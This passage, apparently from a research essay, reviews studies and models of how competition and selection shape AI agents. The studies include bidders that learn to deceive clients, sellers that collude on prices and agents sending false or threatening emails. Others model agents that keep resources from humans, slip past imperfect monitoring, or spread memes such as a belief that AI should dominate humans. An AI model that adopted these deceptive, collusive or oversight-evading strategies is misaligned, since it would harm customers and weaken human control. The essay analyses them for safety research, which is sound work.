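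GPT-4o played the client and also served as an auditor, which could see the private profiles and counted the false claims. The bidders ran on six of the leading models in October 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a five-turn session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

When the original instructions did not mention deception, the results were as follows:

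| Measure, range across six models | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contests won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with at least one false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |

When the instructions allowed deception, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%. The bidders were therefore already lying in most sessions before they had learned anything from competition, and rewriting mainly made them lie in more turns.

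The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those from contests in which each bidder made a single pitch. In those contests, the two bidders' win rates add up to only about 10% on average, even though the client was told to name a winner. In multi-turn debates, the two rates always add up to 100%, and some models won most of their contests without rewriting anything. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the format or the scoring. The deception figures are also hard to interpret. If each session contains one pitch, the percentage of sessions with a false claim should equal the percentage of turns with one, but for Qwen, with deception allowed, the figures are 94% of sessions and 70% of turns.

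Ying and colleagues also compared three ways of guiding the rewrite, using three models and ten scenarios that allowed deception. Agents in the neutral version only reflected on how to do better. Those in the honesty-guided version were told that lying would ruin their reputation, and those in the deception-guided version were told to win at all costs.

Honesty-guided agents often won, and Gemini won every contest. With this guidance, Gemini and Kimi lied in only about 40% of their turns but made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral version. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that honesty needs more elaborate rhetoric, but this measure counts false claims rather than rhetoric. Because the honesty-guided agents lied, the experiment did not test how an honest bidder does against a dishonest one.

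The agents mostly recognised their own deception. In the neutral version, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns, and agents recognised all of their lies when asked to assess themselves. After deception-guided rewriting, Gemini and Qwen recognised only about 70% of theirs. Some agents that admitted a lie excused it as "bluffing" or following instructions.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the tactics carried over to new tasks by taking instructions that had evolved in one scenario and using them in nine others. Agents with their original instructions won 11–22% of the time. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won every time, and honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. The gap between 67% and 100% is three of the nine scenarios. It is also to be expected in this contest, because promising whatever the client asks for works in any scenario if the client can't check, whereas an honest pitch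 has to fit the bidder's real strengths.

### Whether deception was evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". For that to be true, a few honest agents entering a population of deceivers would have to do worse than the deceivers and die out. If each contest has one winner, deceivers win half their contests with one another on average. Honest newcomers would therefore die out if they won 30% of their contests against deceivers, but spread if they won 60%.

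Ying and colleagues did not measure this rate. Their experiment had no population in which some agents were copied and others dropped, so it shows only individual learning. Selection could act on the results if operators copied the instructions of winning bidders. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, to isolate the immediate effect from long-term drift. That choice is reasonable, but it rules out conclusions about long-term stability.

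*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a more suitable method. It starts with equal shares of cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents and applies the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

where x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of all agents. A type spreads while it earns more than the average and declines while it earns less. This models selection directly, although the copying takes place only in the equation.

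The use of one model as both client and auditor is a smaller limitation than the lack of a population. Two human experts who read 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time, and they closely agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. But the experts chose winners from the same transcripts as the client, so their agreement shows that people would have made the same choices, but not that the choices were good. A client with different priorities, or one that asked for references, might have rewarded other tactics.

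### Training on what an audience prefers

Developers can also train a model on an audience's choices. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each chose between the two. El and Zou then trained the model only on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

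The table gives results for the second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model minus 50%, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and model | Gain | Flagged behaviour, before to after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation, 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation, 2.3% to 2.6% |
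| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation, 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation, 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation, 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation, 7.8% to 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Both rose in both models, so in total nine of the ten measures got worse. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. In another case, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

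The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures are on different scales. The first is a gain in win rate in percentage points, as in the table, while the second is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Some of the pairs also combine results from different versions of the training or different models. The 6.3% comes from the first version of the training and the 14.0% from the second. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

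El and Zou evaluated each model on 1,024 items per task. The number of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance, but the rise in Qwen's false social media posts from about 17 to 49 is much harder to dismiss as chance.

Most of Llama's success in sales must also have come from features of its pitches other than misrepresentation. The trained model won about 6 more contests in every 100, but only about 3 more pitches in every 1,000 misrepresented the product. People also preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. If the rise in misrepresentation is real, it looks more like a trait that rose alongside the winning ones than the main reason for winning. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so whether accuracy falls or rises with appeal depends on the model and the task.

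This experiment comes closer to selection than the bidding contest. The audience chose among messages, and training on the winning messages shaped later ones. But there was only one round, and the models did not compete with one another to be copied. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A neutral control would have trained a model on randomly chosen messages, to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from that of training a model on its own writing.

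### Emails between competing businesses

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents that nobody had trained or rewritten for the contest. They ran 20 simulations, each covering a year, in which typically four agents ran vending-machine businesses and competed for the same customers at one location. The agents used 13 different models in all. Their instructions were to make a profit and contained nothing about honesty or collusion.

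The agents sent one another 2,583 emails. A language model classified them, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Li and colleagues counted 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. The figure falls to 4.4% without the false claims, and rises to 16.6% if it includes every email flagged by any of three judge models. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% involved collusion. In one collusion email, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

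Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Among 218 flagged emails with a record of the sender's reasoning, only 33 records confirmed a misaligned intention, and none of these concerned a false factual claim. The records were summaries, so they may have left out some intentions. Another 69 emails looked harmless, but the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misleading someone. The agents also made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked against their own bank records.

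Selection would favour profitable mistakes as readily as profitable lies, but Li and colleagues did not test whether misaligned emails raised the sender's profits. Across 12 models, they found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a model's earnings when running a business alone and its rate of misaligned emails. An operator who chose models by those earnings would probably not have changed the rate much, though 12 models are too few to be confident.

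Misalignment depended more on circumstances. The odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent it one, which would raise a rate of 12.6% to about 19%. The odds were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, but this result was weaker with other judge models. The odds also fell by about 10% every 30 days, although Li and colleagues had expected misalignment to increase over the year.

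This fall also appeared within individual agents, so bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation, though it could explain part of it if it removed the worst-behaved agents. Nobody copied the successful agents or replaced the bankrupt ones. The study therefore mainly shows variation on which selection could act, with rates ranging from 3.5% for one model to 38.1% for another.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

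Competing sellers can also do well at their customers' expense without lying to anyone. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested two agents running on GPT-5.2 in a simulated market. Each agent set the price of one product and could see the other's past prices, but the two could not communicate. Both worked from the same prompt, and after each round a language model used the sellers' records to revise it. Tian ran three rounds of revision using four markets, each lasting 30 periods.

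Economists compare such markets with two sets of prices. At the competitive, or Nash, prices, neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly prices are what a single owner of both products would charge. The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any revision. The revisions did not significantly change total profit, but by the third round each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level (p = 0.03). The sellers behaved similarly in four new markets.

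The revised prompts read like ordinary business advice. Sellers were to keep a steady discount to the competitor's price, avoid matching it exactly, and raise prices when the competitor did. Tian had forbidden the revising model from using the prompt to pass secrets between the sellers, so the sellers coordinated only through prices and a shared strategy.

Tian's experiment is an example of directed learning, in which a model revised one prompt that the sellers shared. Tian kept every revision, and no rival prompts competed. The design also favours coordination, because the model aimed to raise the sellers' combined profit and tested each version of the prompt only against itself. A seller with a different prompt might have undercut the other and taken its customers. If operators copied whichever seller earned more, the undercutting prompt could spread and bring prices down.

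Instructions can also prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost, but notes that firms may have little reason to use one. If operators copied the most profitable prompts, they would tend to drop the instruction.

### Whether reputation and liability protect honest sellers

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their contest leaves out long-term reputation. Erlei and Meub tested several protections of this kind, using GPT-5.1 for all sellers and buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both.

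If buyers can see which treatment they receive, sellers can in theory signal honesty through their prices. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. The buyers in the experiment ignored these margins and looked only at how low the prices were.

Repeat dealing over 16 rounds did not stop the fraud either, because buyers kept buying at low prices despite their losses. When sellers were told to maximise their own earnings, letting buyers recognise individual sellers cut the buyers' total income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, it raised the buyers' income from $103 to $184.

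Liability, a rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem, worked better. In single-round markets, it ended inadequate treatment by definition and brought every buyer into the market, but self-interested sellers still overcharged. Instructing sellers to maximise the total earnings of buyer and seller made them mostly honest even without liability, but they charged so little that they lost money. If bankruptcy removed sellers from this market, it would remove some of the most honest ones.

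*Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for goods that buyers can judge after purchase. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, who rated them afterwards. A single operator controlled the deceptive sellers, which advertised poor cars as good ones. Their ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings. Even when nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they took only 10–17% of revenue, which is under 2% for each deceptive seller and over 27% for each honest one. If operators had copied sellers in proportion to revenue, the share of deceptive sellers would have fallen quickly. Each condition was run only three times, but the result shows that deceptive sellers don't always earn more than honest ones, even when buyers are imperfect.

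More sceptical buyers can help too. When half the sellers in the same market were deceptive, making buyers more suspicious cut the deceptive sellers' share of revenue by roughly 30%. But resisting persuasion can be difficult. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained small models to cross a simulated New York while other agents, also in training, tried to steer them past billboards. Over ten rounds, the share that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. The models rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to visit a billboard, but even in the best round 70.7% still passed one.

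A platform can also punish dishonest sellers without knowing which claims are false. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace in which agents wrote listings for real products. Even with instructions to be honest, 63–80% of the features that the agents added were false. Language models acting as buyers preferred a listing with invented features in at least 80% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had the platform lower a seller's reputation according to complaints, by

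P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation, and c and λ set the size of the penalty. Complaints below the threshold τ cost nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. They kept all their sales under this rule, but only 89% without the threshold. The penalty is larger for sellers with a high reputation because buyers scrutinise them less.

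The penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. When a seller's rating fell, Yang and colleagues also gave the seller a note suggesting that it reconsider its recent changes, without mentioning honesty. When sellers kept a lasting memory of this lesson, the rate of false features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. This drop reflects individual learning, but a penalty could affect selection even if sellers never learned from it, because dishonest sellers would lose sales and operators would have less reason to copy them.

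A seller could still exploit the threshold by misleading only some of its buyers. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled buyers complain, and the platform ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%. The seller could then mislead 10% of its buyers without penalty, since its complaint rate would be exactly 7.5%. If only 10% of misled buyers complained, it could mislead half of its buyers.

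## Whether agents that give resources to humans can survive competition

Selection can work against people by favouring sellers that mislead their customers, though these sellers still need their customers' money. It can also work against people through what agents do with their earnings. An agent might give some of its earnings to humans, or spend them all on making more copies of itself.

Suppose all agents produce the same amount and use what they keep to make copies of themselves. Generous agents give half of their output to humans, so they leave half as many copies as selfish agents, which keep everything. If each generation fully replaces the last, the ratio of selfish to generous agents doubles each generation. Selfish agents that start as 1% of the population make up about 56% after seven generations and over 99% after fourteen. If only 40% of the population is replaced each round,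 selfish agents take about 15 rounds to become a majority. Smaller gifts only delay the outcome. With full replacement, generous agents that gave away 1% of their output would lose their majority after about 460 generations.

The replicator equation, which came up earlier with contests between deceptive and cooperative agents, describes the same process in continuous time. When agents compete for a fixed number of places, its right-hand side is also divided by the average fitness, which changes the speed of the process but not its direction. Let x be the share of selfish agents. If generous agents give away a fraction s of their output, selfish agents have a fitness of 1 and the average is 1 − s(1 − x), so

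dx/dt = s × x(1 − x) / (1 − s(1 − x))

When selfish and generous agents are both present, the selfish share keeps rising until no generous agents remain. Generous agents can survive only if something else multiplies their fitness by at least 1/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of their resources they give away. If they give away half, their fitness must at least double. That advantage could come from other agents refusing to deal with selfish ones, or from humans rewarding generosity.

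### A farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studied whether agents can protect generosity by choosing their trading partners. The agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops. In each round, every barley farm meets one hops farm, and they make beer only if both agree to trade. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

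Some farms close in every round, and existing farms win new ones in proportion to what they invested. Each new farm inherits the constitution (the principles that guide a farm's decisions) of the farm that won it. Each farm can read its partner's constitution before agreeing to trade.

The farms compete for a fixed number of new farms, so if every farm halved its investment, each would win as many as before. The farms as a group can therefore give beer to humans without reducing their expansion, but a farm that gives more than its rivals wins fewer new farms than they do.

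### Why a chain of rules unravels

If every farm shares half its beer and trades with anyone, a selfish newcomer trades just as often, invests twice as much, and spreads. The farms could refuse to trade with partners that don't share, and a selfish newcomer would then have no partners. But a farm that shares and still trades with anyone does just as well as the farms that enforce this rule, so selection doesn't preserve the rule. Once enough farms have stopped enforcing it, selfish farms can spread again.

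A second rule could exclude partners that lack the first one, but then no farm would check for the second rule. Chassang proves that adding more rules never solves the problem. No farm enforces the last rule, so a farm that drops it loses no trades and may gain some. Once farms drop the last rule, nothing enforces the one before it, and this continues until nothing enforces sharing itself.

The proof shows that selection will not restore a lost rule, but it does not show that selection removes one. While every partner complies, the last rule never affects a trade, so farms with and without it grow equally fast. A long chain of rules might therefore decay only slowly, through drift.

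An entirely selfish population, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable. A generous newcomer has less to invest than its neighbours, and one that refuses to trade with selfish farms has almost no trading partners.

Chassang's solution is "norm enforcers", which share their beer and refuse to trade with any partner whose constitution is weaker than their own. A constitution that lacks this refusal rule also counts as weaker, so a farm that drops any part of the constitution can trade only with other defectors.

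Suppose norm enforcers make up 90% of the population and give away half their beer. Their fitness is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, while selfish newcomers, which can trade only among themselves, have a fitness of 0.10. The newcomers die out. They would do better than the enforcers only if their share of the population exceeded

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

which is one third when s is a half. A population of norm enforcers is therefore evolutionarily stable. If selfish farms ever pass one third, however, the same refusals to trade work against the enforcers.

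### Small populations and repeated mutation

Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion of a very large population. In a finite population where mutations keep occurring, selfish farms may occasionally pass the threshold by luck. To test for this, economists let mutations continue at a low rate and calculate the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the mutation rate approaches zero.

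Norm enforcers fail this test. With s at a half, selfish farms need only a third of the population to gain the advantage, but enforcers need two thirds. Chassang calculates the chance that a single mutant's descendants will take over a population of N farms, if one farm is replaced at a time and no further mutations occur. When there are k selfish farms, the odds that the next change removes one instead of adding one are

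(1 − s) × (N − k) / k

Combining these odds for every value of k gives a chance of takeover of

1 / (2 − s)^(N−1)

for one selfish farm among enforcers, and

((1 − s) / (2 − s))^(N−1)

for one enforcer among selfish farms. The second chance is (1 − s)^(N−1) times the first. If mutations are equally likely in both directions, the enforcers' long-run share is therefore

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

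With ten farms and half the beer going to humans (s = 1/2), (1 − s)^9 is 1/512, and the enforcers' share is 1 in 513. Chassang thinks even this is optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it after losing it.

The same formulas can be used to estimate how long a takeover might take. One selfish mutant takes over ten enforcers about 2.6% of the time. With 50 farms its chance is about one in 425 million, and with 100 it is far smaller. If mutations were rare, a large population of enforcers could last for a very long time. Chassang uses this result to help explain why generosity collapsed within 100 rounds in simulations. I doubt that it helps explain the collapse, because farms in those simulations changed their constitutions so often that enforcers could become less common without a rare run of luck.

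### Enforcers that adapt to their numbers

The norm enforcers' weakness is that they keep sharing and refusing trades even when this is ruining them. Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which change their behaviour according to how common they are. For one set of calculations the rules were:

| Pragmatic share of population | Whom they trade with | What they give to humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
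| Below 50% | Anyone | Nothing |
| 50% to 85% | Only one another | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | Only one another | Rises from nothing to half |
| Above 95% | Only one another | Half |

Below 50%, pragmatic farms behave exactly like selfish ones, so they are at no disadvantage. Between 50% and 85% they keep all their beer and have more partners than the selfish farms do, so they grow faster. Once they start to share, they stay ahead as long as

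(1 − s) × p ≥ 1 − p

where p is their share of the population and s the most they give away. This means that p must be at least 1/(2 − s), or two thirds if they give away half. Chassang's condition for stability is that pragmatic farms begin to share only above this point, and begin to refuse trades only once they are at least half of the population and no later than they begin to share.

When the condition holds, selfish farms never have an advantage. Chassang proves that, as mutations between the two types become very rare, a population of any size spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic and sharing with humans. In a large population the fraction should be well above half, because a few selfish farms would have to multiply despite a strong disadvantage to take over.

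The drawback is that humans get nothing while pragmatic farms are outnumbered. Someone who saw only the beer could not tell whether these farms had become permanently selfish or would share again once their numbers recovered. The farms also need to know how common their own type is, which may be hard to find out.

### What happened with language models

Chassang then replaced the mathematical types with language-model agents. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. All the farms in a simulation started with the same short constitution in ordinary language:

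- The altruist constitution told farms to return at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds.
- The altruistic enforcer constitution added a rule to reject partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%.
- The norm enforcer constitution also rejected partners that were not selective in the same way about their own partners.
- The pragmatic constitution told farms to return 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. It relaxed the trading rules when the average share returned in the previous round was below 40%.

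The pragmatic farms never stopped sharing completely, so they were less extreme than in the theory. They also judged the state of the population from their partner and the average gift, without seeing how many farms had each constitution.

In each round, 40 farms closed and new ones took their place. Every farm also had a 25% chance that the language model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. After that, each farm revised its whole constitution, with instructions to preserve what was there and add new observations. A constitution could hold ten principles of up to 50 words each. It was the farm's only memory, so the farm also had to use it to record which seeds grew well.

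The table shows averages from ten runs with each constitution, over all 100 rounds:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Total beer | Trades completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

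Sharing declined over time under every constitution. In rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Commitments to humans tended to weaken, become conditional, or be replaced by notes on seeds and growth, and few farms became purely selfish all at once.

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than altruistic enforcers (p = 0.059), but humans received almost the same amount of beer (p = 0.856) because norm enforcers refused many trades. These refusals were meant to protect generosity, but late in the simulations, farms were still rejecting many trades while giving humans very little. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans about a quarter more beer than either other type, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

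Two simpler models showed the same broad pattern. They struggled to interpret their partners' constitutions, so Chassang summarised these for them. In ten runs per constitution with Qwen3-8B, the share given to humans ranged from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. Pragmatic enforcers also gave humans the largest share in single runs with gpt-5-mini, although in one version the altruistic enforcers shared more than the norm enforcers.

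### How much of the decline was selection

Chassang did not run a neutral control in which new farms went to existing farms at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from selection and how much from the constant rewriting.

A rough calculation suggests that rewriting could explain much of the decline in sharing. Each round, there is a 25% chance that one of ten slots is rewritten, so each principle has a 2.5% chance of disappearing. Even without selection, only about 10% of farms would still have their original sharing rule at round 90 (0.975^90 ≈ 0.10). If those farms gave away half their beer and the others gave nothing, humans would receive about 5%, close to the 6% they received late in the simulations.

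The close match is partly luck, because a rewritten principle might itself promise something to humans, and each farm's general revision could strengthen or weaken its commitments. The rewriting may also have added more principles about growth, because the model was given the number of new farms each farm had won.

The same calculation gives an average of about 18% over all 100 rounds. Altruists shared less than that, as selection against generosity would predict, and the three kinds of enforcer shared more. This fits Chassang's theory, but repetition in the constitutions could also explain it. The altruist constitution mentions returning beer to humans in only one principle, whereas the pragmatic one does so in three. If a farm lost one of the three, the others could still prompt the model to share. A control with random copying would show how much this repetition helps.

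Chassang chose high rates of turnover and rewriting to make evolution faster and the simulations cheaper, which further limits the comparison. An operator could prevent rewriting from eroding the sharing rule by freezing the rule and letting agents edit only their notes on seeds, though selection would remain.

### If agents could not read each other's constitutions

Enforcement works in the farming game because a farm can see its partner's principles. If those principles were hidden, a selfish farm could trade with everyone while keeping all its beer, as in the simple case at the start.

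*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies this question more generally, for pairs of players whose preferences evolve. A stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, and must be a Nash equilibrium, like the competitive prices in Tian's market, if they can't. In the farming game, the Nash equilibrium is to give humans nothing, because a farm that keeps more beer always has more to invest.

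Efficiency here means efficiency for the players, however, and the humans in the farming game are not players. Visible preferences therefore don't generally favour gifts to humans. They do in Chassang's game only because the enforcers make such gifts a condition of trade. Agents could use the same power to enforce a norm that benefits only themselves.

Chassang acknowledges that the assumption of visible constitutions is strong. Anthropic has published many details of the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, but an outsider can't easily check whether a model applies it in every important decision. Agents could instead judge one another by their past choices, though a selfish agent might then behave well only when others were watching.

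Enforcement also works only if agents need one another. Chassang notes that enforcement would fail if production became heavily concentrated, because a farm that grew both crops could ignore every refusal. The model is meant to describe a speculative and distant future, but Chassang sees similar dynamics in a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face.

### Markets in which humans control the electricity

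Humans could also do the policing themselves. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market economy in which people own the firms and decide how much electricity each machine gets. Each machine's software divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into goods. Copying errors occasionally produce a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement.

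If buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, prices can limit the spread of machines that make too many copies. When these machines sell for nothing, a firm that owns one has no reason to use electricity to make surplus copies. If every machine sold for the same price, the over-producing machines would still spread, even if buyers knew what the software did.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, each machine gets the same amount of electricity and the over-producers multiply. The only evolutionarily stable outcome is then for machines to produce only machines, so people consume nothing even though they still control the electricity.

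Ely and Szentes's main result is that this remains the only stable outcome when monitoring is almost perfect. In this version, buyers see how many copies a machine made, plus a random error of at most a. Suppose they destroy the copies whenever the reading is too high to have come from an efficient machine. A machine that makes h copies then leaves, on average, at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(y) is the probability that the error is no greater than y. When h is just above 1, a small increase in h adds more copies than monitoring removes, so the machine's line grows.

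For example, suppose errors range up to 0.1 in either direction and become steadily less likely as they get larger. Buyers would have only a 0.5% chance of detecting a machine that makes 1.01 copies. Its line would grow by about 0.5% per generation and take over 900 generations to go from 1% of the machines to half. A machine that made 1.05 copies would be detected much more easily, so its line would shrink.

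If errors reached only 0.01, the most successful over-producer would gain about 0.005% per generation and would need over 90,000 generations to reach half. Better monitoring therefore slows this growth greatly in this example, although the economy is unstable either way. The theorem does not cover speed, which matters more than stability when deciding whether monitoring is worth paying for.

The proof also assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely and larger ones impossible, buyers would have a 5% chance of detecting the machine that makes 1.01 copies. They could then eliminate its line by destroying the copies they detected. Whether "almost perfect" monitoring can contain over-producers therefore depends on how the errors are distributed.

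This model challenges the view that people stay in control as long as they act as breeders. Boudry counted the separate choices of thousands of people as breeding, and the firms in this market make such choices. Each firm responds only to prices, and together their choices leave people with nothing to consume. But the people in the model cannot modify the software, and they have no government or other way to act together. Real people would presumably notice falling consumption long before it reached zero, and could agree to cut off the machines responsible.

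### When humans help the agents that help them

The humans in the farming game receive beer but give nothing in return. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that generous agents can survive if people have something to offer them. AI agents of the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them at once. If humans then restore only the agents that have been helpful, helping people insures an agent against such failures.

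*Alignment by Socialization* uses the same evolutionary framework and gives a simpler example of why such insurance can pay. In 80% of generations the environment rewards agents that do their assigned task, and in the other 20% it rewards agents that follow a rule of conduct. Each agent can do only one of the two. A lineage whose agents all do the task dies out the first time conduct counts, so it has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. If a fraction f of agents do the task, and unrewarded agents leave no copies, the lineage's long-run growth is proportional to

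f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

which is highest when f is 0.8. The most successful lineage therefore follows the rule a fifth of the time, although an individual agent would leave more copies on average by always doing the task.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a shared failure occurs with probability p in each cycle of training and deployment. Helping people costs an agent a fraction c of its resources. After a failure, humans restore a helpful agent with probability q and a selfish one with probability 1 − q. R is the agents' capacity to restore themselves divided by the humans' capacity to restore them. If humans offer nothing except restoration, selection favours lineages whose agents help in a fraction

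p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + R) / (2q − 1)

of cases. The formula applies when q is above a half, and results below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1.

If failures occur in 2% of cycles, helping takes 10% of an agent's resources, humans make no mistakes and agents can't restore themselves, then agents help 20% of the time. Helping disappears if the humans' accuracy, q, falls below about 86%. It also disappears once the agents' capacity to restore themselves reaches about a fifth of the humans', however accurate the humans are. If agents had to give up half their resources, like the generous farms, they would help at most 4% of the time.

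The insurance also requires agents of one lineage to act independently, so that some help while others don't. Copies of one language model with the same instructions may well behave alike. If they all acted together, selection would favour either lineages that always help or lineages that never do. In the example where helping carries a 10% penalty, 90% accuracy would sustain helping about 8% of the time if agents acted independently, but not at all if they acted together.

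Ordinary payment can sustain much more generosity than insurance. Suppose humans also reward agents in normal times with a fraction B of an agent's usual output, and make the same proportion of mistakes. Selection favours agents that always help if

(2q − 1) × B ≥ c

If people can tell helpful agents from selfish ones with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of output is enough to offset the 10% that helpful agents give up. The reward must go mainly to the agents that helped. If helpful agents make people richer or more numerous, and people then support every AI system equally, selfish lineages get the same benefit without giving anything up.

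Several changes could remove agents' incentive to give resources to humans. Agents might invest in their own backups, or grow so numerous that humans could restore only a few of them. People might also stop checking which agents are helpful, because checking takes individual effort and everyone shares the benefit. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, so in their model it would take human generations to disappear, but people could stop much sooner if they simply relied on others to check.

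Lo and Zhao also consider what would happen if people first made agents helpful by controlling which systems could spread, then lost that control. If people then restored all agents alike and gave no rewards, agents that always gave up 5% of their resources would steadily decline relative to selfish agents. The ratio of helpful to selfish agents would fall by about 92% over 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao treat as roughly one human generation. The model's parameters are hard to estimate, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

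## How behaviour spreads between agents that are not copied

In the arithmetic market and the farming game, a trait became common because the agents with it left more copies. A trait can also pass between agents that already exist, which researchers call cultural transmission. For example, one agent finds a trick and writes it in a shared file, others read the file, and soon the whole team uses the trick, although nobody has copied or replaced any of them.

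Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that spreads from mind to mind, such as a tune or a catchphrase. Among AI agents, a meme might be a way of passing a test or a rule about whom to trust. A meme's fitness is the number of agents that adopt it, and it can spread widely without helping those agents or their users.

A similar process occurs in bacteria. Animals get nearly all their genes from their parents, which is called vertical transmission. Bacteria can also pass small rings of DNA to their neighbours, sometimes across species, which is called horizontal transmission. A gene for antibiotic resistance can therefore reach a strain that never evolved it. Likewise, a trick that one company's model develops can reach another company's model through shared code, and it can remain in that code after operators shut down the agent that first used it.

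Some memes include an instruction to pass them on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite such ideas and kept the versions that spread best. They then planted each idea in one member of a six-agent coding team, and counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea by the end. Devotion to whale welfare spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which stopped to discuss whales and started a conservation project. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents.

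Most of these ideas spread poorly when they had to pass through one agent to reach the others, because that agent often failed to pass them on. A short warning in the system prompt also made agents almost immune to them. Ideas that spread by open persuasion therefore seem fairly easy to stop at present. Useful tricks can spread without persuasion, because agents have their own reasons to adopt them.

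### Imitation, selection and bias

A meme can become common for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 30% of the notes in a shared file recommend a shortcut.

- **Imitation.** If each new agent copies a note at random, about 30% of them will use the shortcut. The share can drift up or down by luck, but nothing pushes it in either direction.
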